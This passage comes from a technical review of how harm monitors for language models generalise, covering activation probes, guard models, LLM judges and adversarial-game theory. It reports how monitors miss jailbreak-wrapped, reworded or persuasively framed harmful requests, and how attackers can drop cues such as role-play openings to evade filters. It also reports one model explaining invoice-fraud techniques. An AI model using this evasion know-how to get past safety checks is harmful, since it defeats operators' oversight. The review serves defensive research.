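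Some of the harm signal evidently lies in those directions. They contain 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3. In the earlier calculation with a single context direction, an overlap of that size lowered AUC by only about one point. A small average loss is therefore unsurprising, but the calculation did not predict changes as large as 34 points on individual datasets.

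Fomin says this evidence is consistent with an overlap between harm and dataset identity but does not prove that the two are causally entangled. The tuning was reasonable but not exhaustive, and Fomin does not claim that no DANN setting works. The seven fixes also omit several obvious candidates, including IRM, V-REx and matching within each class. The last would have been possible because 12 of the datasets contain malicious prompts and 11 contain harmless ones.

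### Guards and judges on the same prompts

Text classifiers were no more uniform than the probe. Fomin compared the held-out Llama probe with two guard models from Meta, setting its threshold each time to match the guard's false-alarm rate on harmless datasets:

| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
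| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |

The probe did much worse than Llama Guard on the kind of attack Llama Guard was built to detect, but better on other kinds. At the strict threshold, the probe lost most of this advantage. The comparison may favour the guards, since their developers could have trained them on some of these public datasets, whereas the probe was always tested on datasets it had never seen.

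Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge the prompts, using four versions of the instructions. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that reached 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but with those instructions the model also flagged 91% of harmless emails from one of the injection datasets. A judge of this kind is sensitive to the wording of its instructions as well as the wording of the prompts.

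### Reading harm or reading a plan to refuse

A monitor is most useful for a harmful request that the model is about to answer. A probe that merely reads the model's intention to refuse will miss such a request, even if it does very well on ordinary tests. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe the score that a monitor of model m gives to prompt x as a mixture:

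s_m(x) = a · J_m(x) + b · P_m(x) + noise

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and what it asks for. P reflects the model's plan to refuse and rises with its probability of refusing. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary data because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. They diverge when a persuasive framing leads the model to answer. P then falls, and a score made up mostly of P falls with it.

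Mishra and colleagues distinguished the two with prompts on which models disagree. Take models A and B and all the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors read only the text, and read it the same way, Π is 0. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so if A's monitor ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered 60% of the time, B's monitor does the same for B only 40% of the time, and the two figures sum to 1. A positive Π means that each monitor follows its own model's behaviour. For comparison, the probability that the model's reply will open with a typical refusal word, which is a direct reading of the plan, had a Π of 0.45.

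The study covers 15 open models and 38 activation readers, each a combination of method, training set and position in the prompt. One of the methods is Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's activations at every layer with the average activations of harmful and of harmless examples. Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the last token of the user's request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply, which is part of the fixed chat template. The same method therefore reads mainly the request at the first position and largely the model's decision a few tokens later. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this test would miss a plan that all the models shared.

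#### Comparison with word counts

On unaltered prompts, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues then collected 2,248 reworded prompts whose wording suggests the wrong class. The 1,712 harmful prompts use slang, misspellings, persuasive justifications or jailbreak wrappers. The 536 harmless prompts use the same jailbreak wrappers or contain alarming idioms, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

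They compared monitors that read the end of the request with classifiers that see only the text. One of the text classifiers uses TF-IDF, a weighted count of words and word pairs that gives less weight to those found in most prompts. Except for Llama Guard, which its developers had trained separately, all the classifiers in this table learned from the same 2,000 examples per class. The last column sets each threshold so that the classifier flags as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%:

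| Classifier | Median AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The original form of Latent Guard, trained on 100 examples per class, had a median AUC of 0.62 and ranked prompts less accurately than TF-IDF did for all 15 models. The smaller training set explains little of its poor performance, since 20 times as much data raised its AUC by only about 0.03.

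The linear probe beat word counts by 0.06, so the activations contain information beyond vocabulary. But the classifier on sentence embeddings did about as well without access to the monitored model. The probe's one clear advantage was on persuasively framed requests, where its AUC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's and it was ahead for all 15 models.

#### The gain just before the reply

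Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful reworded prompts across the 15 models, compared with 32.1% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The difference between these medians overstates the benefit, because the median gain within a model was 7.4 points. Gains for individual models ranged from −3.1 to +16.3 points.

Most of this gain seems to come from measuring the decision to refuse more finely. Detectors that Mishra and colleagues built to identify refusal caught about as much, between 40% and 45%. The linear probe also got worse at this position when given more harm labels, which should have improved it if it were detecting harm. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8.2 percentage points more than the refusals did, and with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points less.

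The baseline of 32.1% is also too low, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An outside language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The test therefore credits a monitor for flagging prompts that the model had already partly declined.

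Across all 38 readers, none with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain above 3 points, and all with a Π of 0.25 or more gained at least 4. Readers that follow the model's decision to refuse or comply also copy its mistakes. Gemma-3-12B refused a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay, and Latent Guard flagged the harmless prompt just before the reply. When a user presented a request about faking invoices as fraud prevention, the model explained the techniques, and Latent Guard, the linear probe and Llama Guard 3 all failed to flag the request.

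How well these monitors appear to perform depends on the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using plain harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak-wrapped harmful prompts that the models had answered, but also 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. The false alarms weaken the apparent evidence that activations reveal harm when behaviour doesn't. When the threshold was set using only the prompts with alarming idioms, the probe's detection rate was 47 percentage points higher than that of the models' refusals. At this setting the probe disregarded the idioms but still reacted to jailbreak wrappers, flagging 59% of the harmless prompts that had them.

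These comparisons depend on thresholds set using about 24 harmless prompts per model, and on harm labels inherited from the source datasets. Mishra and colleagues also tested only readers that use a single token.

### Why two studies of probes disagree

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes collapse on unfamiliar data, while McKenzie and colleagues reported a mean AUC above 0.91 on datasets the probes had not seen. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

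| | Wang and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Malicious prompts | High-stakes conversations |
| Training data | One harmful and one harmless dataset | Synthetic conversations in many styles |
| Activations used | Last token only | All tokens, in the best probes |
| Test data | Datasets with a single class | Datasets with equal shares of both classes |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUC |

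Wang and colleagues trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On two unseen harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes classified between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful across seven language models. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in an unseen harmless dataset as harmless.

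The difference in measure could explain much of this collapse, but not all of it. A uniform drop in scores lowers the catch rate at a fixed threshold without lowering the AUC. But with one of the two training sets, six of the seven probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the harmless dataset. The probe on Gemma-3-27B, for instance, flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, which could not have happened at any threshold if harmful prompts had still ranked above harmless ones.

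Training data probably matters more. Fomin's main probe also reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a single final token, and Fomin tested it on the same two datasets, which allows a rough comparison:

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two datasets (Wang and colleagues, two versions) | 15.2% or 41.7% | 7.5% or 29.0% |
| All of Fomin's other datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% |

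More varied training helped on both. Some of the improvement on AdvBench must come from HarmBench, a closely related benchmark that remained in the training data. With AdvBench and HarmBench both held out, Fomin's overall accuracy was 44.6%, not far above that of the better of Wang and colleagues' two versions.

McKenzie and colleagues put much more effort into the training data. They had GPT-4o invent situations and then write several messages for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. When single words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label, they removed the examples that depended on those words. This was meant to address a shortcut by editing the data, without a special training objective. They also found that probes using only the last token consistently performed badly, while those that combined all the tokens performed best. Wang and colleagues used the last token,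 as did Fomin, so their results may understate what a better-designed probe could do.

High-stakes conversations are also easier to detect than malicious prompts. A conversation is high-stakes if its outcome could have serious consequences for someone, as when a patient asks about medication. The subject alone often determines the label, and people with a medical emergency have no reason to disguise it. A detector of malicious prompts has to separate malicious from harmless requests on the same subject. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the labelling rule stayed the same, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the hardest cases by discarding conversations it found ambiguous.

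A classifier with an AUC above 0.91 can still make many errors at the threshold an operator would use, as the earlier catch rate of 43% at a 1% false positive rate showed. Handwritten tests by McKenzie and colleagues also found failures much like those of simpler probes. A question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery was classified as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". A request for advice on "responsible money laundering" could escape detection, and so could a harmful question placed after a request for a holiday itinerary.

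#### Sentence patterns and trigger words

Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts, the probes correctly passed between 83% and 100% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on patterns of instruction more than on meaning. In a separate test, harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, caused false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

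These probes tended to call any unfamiliar text harmless, as they did with HarmBench. This tendency could also explain the rephrasing result, since rephrased prompts are less familiar. The probes would then have been right because of the unfamiliar wording rather than the harmless content. Under either explanation, the wording changed the verdict while the content stayed harmless, which is a clear failure of counterfactual invariance.

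Wang and colleagues also compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes usually exceeded 95% accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that the probes use vocabulary too.

The language models judged the prompts much more accurately than the probes did. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The prompts in these datasets are public, well known and open about their purpose, so accuracy would probably be lower on disguised requests. Still, a model can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in cases where a probe of its activations fails.

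### Drift in the activations

All these tests change the prompts, but an update to the language model can also shift the activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this drift in the workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by perturbing the embeddings that safety classifiers read. A perturbation of magnitude 0.02 on embeddings of length 1, which turns them by about one degree, lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with high confidence, so an operator who watched for uncertain verdicts would miss most of the errors.

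Applying the same shift to every embedding would have left a linear classifier's AUC at 0.85, so the perturbation must have moved different inputs differently. The size of the effect is still surprising, because in 4,096 dimensions a random displacement of 0.02 typically moves an embedding by only 0.0003 along any one direction. Random drift of this size could erase a linear classifier's ranking only if harmful and harmless inputs were extremely close together.

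Sahoo and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, separated the two classes 20% worse than their base models. But Wang and colleagues found that probes of base and tuned models failed to a similar degree on unseen data.

The drop to 0.50 is a warning about sensitivity, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a real update, which may not resemble an artificial perturbation. Linear probes are quick to retrain. Fomin's took minutes, so an operator can refit one after every update, provided that the labelled examples still resemble the traffic.

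### The premises under test

Premise 1 is that the training environments vary in the cues that will shift. The design used by Wang and colleagues almost guaranteed that this was false, because with one dataset per class, nothing in the training data distinguished harm from the style of the harmful dataset. Fomin's collection came much closer to meeting the premise, but the gap remained. Model updates also violate the premise when a probe is fitted to a single version of a model, because its training data contains no variation between versions.

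Only Fomin tested premise 2, the removal of context cues, and the test was inconclusive. Fomin reports how the fixes changed accuracy, but not how well a new classifier could still identify the dataset afterwards. DANN may have failed to help because the cues survived training, or because training removed evidence of harm along with them. The projection result is easier to interpret because the projection certainly removed the directions that one classifier used. Its effect on InjecAgent suggests that it also removed evidence of harm, which counts against premise 3.

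The findings are mixed on premise 3, that what remains is enough to recognise harm. The models' direct answers show that they can recognise openly harmful requests. But the readers that Mishra and colleagues tested at the end of the request extracted little more than a text embedding did, and none clearly beat the models' own refusals on the full set of reworded prompts. Neither study removed context, so both measure how much evidence of harm a simple reader can find before any attempt at invariance.

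Premise 4, a stable relation between that evidence and harm, is the hardest to isolate. A held-out dataset can differ from the training data in what its labels mean as well as in style. InjecAgent labels a request to email someone's search history to a third party as malicious because it arrived inside a tool result, though the same words from the account's owner might be innocent. AdvBench labels requests as malicious based on what they ask for. A probe trained on AdvBench that fails on InjecAgent may therefore have learned AdvBench's rule correctly. Some of Fomin's gap could be this kind of concept shift, which removing context cannot fix.

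## When an adversary chooses what shifts

Fomin's held-out datasets existed before the probes, so their contents could not depend on the probes' mistakes. People who misuse a language model can find out what its filter flags before deciding what to send. Premise 4, that the retained features have a stable relation to harm, must then hold for every kind of request they can send, including kinds that no dataset contains.

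### A game with one round

In the simplest model of this situation, a defender picks a classifier f, and an adversary who knows f then picks the environment in which it does worst. The adversary can only pick from the choice set C. The defender should therefore pick the classifier that solves

min over f of max over e in C of R_e(f)

where R_e(f) is the average loss of f in environment e. The causal predictor is the solution for one very large choice set, which contains every shift that leaves the label and its dependence on its causes alone.

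Changing which moves the adversary can make can lead to a different classifier. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) calls modelling the adversary's actions the key step in robust learning and compares two earlier models. In one, the adversary can move an input a limited distance in any direction, so the most damaging move is straight towards the decision boundary. In the other, which Globerson and Roweis proposed in 2006, the adversary can delete a limited number of features and will delete the most informative ones.

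Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, consider choice sets built from the training environments. Suppose first that the adversary can mix these environments in any proportions. The error on a mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its parts, so it cannot exceed the error on the worst training environment. Guarding against every mixture is therefore the same as minimizing the largest error across the training environments, which is what Group DRO does.

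For the toy filter, the worst mixture is B alone, where the role-play rule is wrong on 15% of requests. The content rule is wrong on 20% everywhere, so a defender who expects only mixtures of A and B should keep the role-play shortcut.

To represent shifts that go beyond the training environments, the paper that introduced V-REx allows slightly negative weights. The weights must still add up to 1, and none may be lower than −α. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the adversary's best move is again an extreme one, with a weight of −α on every environment except the worst. For the toy filter's shortcut, which is wrong on 5% of requests in A, this gives an error of

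(1 + α) · 15% − α · 5% = 15% + α · 10%

The content rule becomes the better choice once α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.5, the combination corresponds to an environment where the opening appears in 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation.

But no value of α covers the most obvious attack, which is to delete the opening. The opening's frequencies in harmful and harmless requests add up to 100% in both A (95% + 5%) and B (85% + 15%), and any combination whose weights add up to 1 preserves this total. If attackers delete the opening, its frequency among harmful requests falls to 0%, while other users still include it in about 10% of harmless ones. The total is then about 10%, so no reweighting of A and B can produce this traffic. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves suggest that reweighting may be the wrong model for generalising to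 new domains.

### A game with many rounds

A developer can retrain a filter after an attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues represent this with a game of T rounds. In round t, the defender chooses the classifier's parameters β_t. The adversary then chooses weights for a fixed set of known environments, and the defender suffers the average loss f_t(β_t) under that combination. The game measures the defender's success by regret:

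regret = Σₜ f_t(β_t) − min over β of Σₜ f_t(β)

Regret is the defender's total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier chosen with full knowledge of all T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually does about as well as that classifier. Without this comparison, the game would repeat the one-round game, with the same safest classifier and worst environment every time.

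The achievable regret depends on the adversary's powers:

| Weights the adversary can choose | When the adversary chooses | Lowest growth of regret | Method that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures only | After seeing each classifier | log T | Ordinary training on all rounds so far |
| Negative weights down to −α | Before the game starts | √T | The same, with random noise added to the objective |
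| Negative weights down to −α | After seeing each classifier | T | None does better |

Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log T and multiplies √T by ten. For mixtures, no method improves on the growth rate of ordinary training, even if it knows all the environments in advance. For the case in the second row, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping regret below linear growth is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. The noisy version of ordinary training needs a solver for a hard optimisation problem.

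The impossibility result in the last row concerns an adversary with more power than one who has to send actual requests, so it is less alarming than it looks. With α = 1, the proof uses two environments in which a classifier with a single parameter β has losses of β² and β⁴ + β²/2. When the defender picks a β between −1 and 1, the adversary plays twice the first loss minus the second, or 1.5β² − β⁴, which is never negative in that range but equals −10 at β = 2. When the defender picks a β outside that range, the adversary plays β², which is then at least 1 but would have been 0 at β = 0. Over many rounds, the defender would have done much better by always choosing 0 or always choosing 2. But these losses are squared errors, and real traffic cannot produce a squared error of −10. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights may not correspond to any probability distribution.

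Retraining on labelled examples of an attack can restore much of the toy filter's detection without an invariance penalty. Suppose the first round's traffic is ordinary, but in the second round attackers delete every role-play opening and the filter catches nothing. If the developer pools equal amounts of labelled data from both rounds, the opening appears in 45% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Ordinary training then produces a filter that flags any request with at least one of the two cues. It would catch 80% of the harmful requests from which attackers had deleted the opening, and wrongly flag 28% of harmless ones.

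Those labels are a strong requirement. In the repeated game, the defender learns the full loss function after every round, but the operator of a misuse filter may never find out which harmful requests it let through. The theorems also assume a strongly convex loss, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single best setting. Squared error for a linear model usually qualifies, but the loss of a neural network as a function of its weights does not. A defender can also have low regret and still make many errors. If every fixed classifier would have missed half of the attacks, a defender with no regret may still miss half of them.

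Rosenfeld and colleagues intend the repeated game to supplement the one-round game, which they consider suitable when even a tiny mistake is fatal. The owner of a spam filter can accept some losses while learning, but the owner of a filter against requests for weapons may not be able to.

### The toy filter under attack

When attackers delete every role-play opening, the ordinary filter catches none of their requests, but the content-only filter still catches 80%. If they also avoid naming malware, the content-only filter catches none either. Invariance to the opening protects the filter only against attackers who change nothing else, so its value depends on how much the other changes would hinder them.

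Suppose that hiding the opening reduces an attacker's gain by 1, perhaps because the model is less willing to answer a bare request. Hiding the content cue reduces it by 5, because a vaguer request gets a less useful answer. An attacker who values success at 3 gains 3 − 1 = 2 by evading the ordinary filter but would lose 2 by evading the content-only filter, so invariance deters this attacker from disguising the request. An attacker who values success at 6 still gains 6 − 5 = 1 by evading the content-only filter, so is not deterred.

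The next table compares three filters, assuming that attackers know the filter and hide a cue only when it pays:

| Filter flags requests with | False-alarm rate | Catch rate, success worth 0.5 | Success worth 3 | Success worth 5.5 | Success worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The role-play opening | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The content cue | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one of the two | 28% | 98% | 80% | 72% | 0% |

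The content-only filter catches more attackers than the ordinary one only when they value success at between 1 and 5. Below that range, attackers don't hide anything, and the ordinary filter catches more. Above it, neither filter catches any. The content-only filter also flags twice as many innocent users, whoever the attackers are.

The filter in the last row resists attack longest because 72% of harmful requests contain both cues, and hiding both takes 6 units of effort. It is not invariant, since its verdict can depend on the opening, and this causes more false alarms. But removing the context cue would make an attack easier.

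Research on adversaries who delete features reached a similar conclusion early on. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) describes Globerson and Roweis as designing classifiers that avoid relying on small sets of features. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019) considers an adversary who can change a fixed number of features in every test input, and builds a classifier that needs no further labels after training. The classifier combines many simple rules by voting. For example, if eleven rules each read different features, an adversary who can change two features can flip at most two votes. An input that eight of the rules classified correctly would still have six correct votes, a majority, whereas the filter that reads only one cue can fail when that cue is changed.

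A missing feature is hard to treat as a sign of tampering because, as *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* points out, features are also missing for innocent reasons. In the toy example, 90% of harmless requests have no role-play opening, so its absence is weak evidence that an attacker removed it.

An invariant filter therefore needs to retain features that attackers cannot easily change without losing what they want from the model. A feature can be stable across datasets and still be easy to change. For example, the name of a piece of malware may be equally common in the harmful requests of every dataset because nobody who wrote them had a reason to avoid it. An attacker who does have a reason can describe the malware instead. Features that are hard to change can also vary across datasets. Someone who wants an AI agent to break into a network must let it run commands, which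 makes the commands hard to hide. But commands are much more common in agent logs than in chat data, so a method that removes whatever distinguishes the datasets might remove them too. How hard each change is also depends on the defences around the classifier, which the next section covers.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives a general argument for removing irrelevant features. If a classifier uses even one feature that a correct judge does not need, an attacker can change that feature until the classifier's verdict flips, while the judge still regards the input as nearly the same. If the classifier instead ignores a feature that the judge does need, an attacker can change what the input means without changing the verdict.

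Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this second mistake excessive invariance. They studied an image classifier that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. It computes its class probabilities from only ten of those numbers for handwritten digits, or 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers combined the numbers used for classification from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. The classifier's accuracy was similar to that of other networks of its time, with an ImageNet error of 29.5% compared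 with 24.7% to 30.4% for four others. An approximate version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network.

In a further experiment, they added a perfect shortcut to the training images of the digits. In one version, a single pixel's position gave away the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images lacked the pixel or had random textures:

| Planted cue | Network and training | Training error | Test error |
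|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Standard network | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| Pixel | Reversible network | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Pixel | Reversible network, modified loss | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Texture | Standard network | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| Texture | Reversible network | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Texture | Reversible network, modified loss | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%, so the standard network barely used the digit's shape when it could use the texture. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence, so the shape adds nothing once the pixel predicts the label perfectly. The toy filter is excessively invariant in the same way, because its decisions don't depend on the mention of malware.

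Their modified loss adds a second classifier that tries to predict the digit from the numbers that the main classifier ignores, and trains the network to make this second classifier fail. This removes information about the label from the ignored numbers, which forces the main classifier to take account of all the evidence. DANN also trains a network against a second classifier, but does so to remove information about context from the part of the representation that the main classifier reads. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that their modified loss preserves the information about the label under a shift, provided that, among other conditions, the shift doesn't make the ignored numbers more informative. Within the same architecture, the modified loss reduced the test error by 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. They highlight larger improvements, of up to 38 points, but those are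 measured against the standard network.

### Robustness to the wrong changes

Training a classifier to withstand small changes can make it more invariant than it should be. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that image classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why and measure the effect.

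The developer must define which changes count as small, usually by setting a maximum distance ε between the pixels of two images. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into one of another class. If ε is below ε*, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that don't affect the class. If ε is above ε*, a classifier that gives the same answer after every change within ε must give the same answer to some images of different classes. A better measure of distance could avoid this problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

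Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, the only image task for which strong robustness was achievable at the time. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly however an attacker changed the pixels, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. An automated method altered 100 images by moving each towards a similar-looking image of another digit, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a selection of altered and unaltered images. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

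The certified classifier agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, though it looked very robust because it gave 96% of the automated examples their original label. The guarantee was mathematically correct but covered changes that turn one digit into another. In a separate test with changes to a small number of pixels, an undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the examples that had changed class, while five robust classifiers agreed on between 27% and 58%.

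Ordinary test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the dataset contains few images of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an example in which the true label z is +1 or −1. The first feature equals z/2 and always determines the label. The second is +1 or −1 and agrees with z only 50.5% of the time in the real world, but about 95% of the time in a tidied dataset. Changing each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not of the second. A classifier made robust to changes of this size therefore relies on the second feature. It is about 95% accurate on the dataset, even under attack, but barely better than chance outside it.

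A text classifier can have the same problem if its developer defines irrelevant changes too broadly. "Which of these medicines are safe to combine?" and "Which of these medicines are dangerous to combine?" differ by one word, and a guard trained to ignore all one-word changes could not distinguish them. It is safer to vary features that are actually irrelevant. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits in training, the robust classifiers agreed with people more often, although those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

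### When robust training favours context

Robustness to an attacker can also conflict with robustness to natural shifts. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) study adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to increase its loss. In their linear model, the outcome depends only on core features, but spurious features correlate with the core ones. The attacker can add any change δ of size at most ε to the input.

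For a linear predictor with weights θ, the attacker can move the prediction by ε times a measure of the size of θ. The measure depends on how the attacker's budget works. Suppose that a core and a spurious feature are so closely correlated that a predictor can use either one or split its weight between them. The table gives the largest error the attacker can add:

| The attacker's budget limits | Core feature only | Equal use of both | Equal use of both, spurious feature on three times the scale |
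|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the changes (ℓ₁) | ε | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| The Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂) | ε | 0.71ε | 0.53ε |
| The largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε | ε | 0.67ε |

Under the first two budgets, an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on the core feature if the predictor uses nothing else. A predictor that also uses the spurious feature forces the attacker to split the budget, which makes the attack harder, as the second cue did in the toy filter. Under the third budget, the attacker can change every feature by the maximum amount at once, so using the spurious feature helps only if it is on a larger scale. The predictor can then give it a smaller weight, so the same change does less damage.

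The protection disappears when the correlation breaks. In simulations, Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarially trained predictors that used all features with ones that used only core features. The predictors that used spurious features were consistently more vulnerable to shifts that broke the correlation, even when they had done better before the shift.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, half with an ℓ₂ budget and half with an ℓ∞ budget. One test replaced each photograph's background with one from another photograph, either of the same class or chosen at random. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a classifier relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than ordinarily trained models. In one ℓ₂ model the drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.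 On the waterbirds and landbirds, all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ℓ∞ models also had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary models when birds on their usual background were compared with birds on the other one.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which complicates these comparisons. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on the originals. When noise or blur degraded both the object and the background, this ratio was about the same for adversarially and ordinarily trained models. When the photographs showed household objects in unusual positions and places, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained models, which supports the explanation that they depend more on context. For some larger models, however, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the theory doesn't explain.

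The reverse effect also occurred when Moayeri and colleagues tinted training images so that the tint predicted the class. A stronger correlation between tint and class made ordinary classifiers more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same correlation. A context cue can therefore defend against an attacker who cannot easily change it, but not against one who can, as when the cue is a role-play opening. Moayeri and colleagues' theory also assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is often untrue of text.

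*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained small artificial models on data with 70 features designed to be non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 features at every level of sparsity tested, even at levels where an ordinarily trained model had room to represent every feature. This is compatible with the results on backgrounds if adversarial training keeps features that are hard for the simulated attacker to change, whether or not they are the right evidence for the label. A developer of a safety classifier would then need a simulated attacker that has difficulty changing the same features as real attackers. The experiment used a toy model, though, so it doesn't show how large classifiers behave.

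### Why a good average does not limit the worst case

A classifier can have high average accuracy on held-out datasets and still fail completely in an environment that an adversary chooses. If its average error over 17 held-out datasets is 5%, its error could be 85% on one of them and zero on the rest. Reporting each dataset separately would expose this failure, but it wouldn't measure performance on requests unlike those in any of the 17. In the extreme case of the planted pixel, the network went from misclassifying no images to misclassifying three quarters of them when that single pixel was removed.

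More test data from the same sources would not necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that looks invariant in training but fails in distant environments. It differs from a truly invariant classifier on only about 4 in a million training inputs, so a developer would need about 250,000 test inputs from the training environments to expect one on which the two might disagree. That number grows exponentially with the number of environmental features.

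The worst-case inputs can also come from a distribution on which the classifier does well on average. If a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests in a dataset, an attacker who tries harmful requests at random from the same distribution needs 100 attempts on average to find one that gets through. If the filter always classifies the same request the same way, the attacker can then reuse that request, and the catch rate on that attacker's traffic falls to 0 while the catch rate on the dataset stays at 99%. A higher average catch rate increases the number of attempts that random search needs, but an attacker who learns from each of the filter's decisions may need far fewer.

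Rosenfeld and colleagues, in their paper on repeated games, argue that planning only for the worst case is often too conservative, because most distribution shifts are not adversarial. Natural and adversarial shifts affect a misuse filter at the same time. An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by averaging over representative samples of ordinary traffic, since innocent users don't alter their requests to cause false alarms. But attackers try to avoid being caught, so the relevant catch rate is the one that remains after they make the most damaging changes their resources allow.

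## What limits the adversary in deployment

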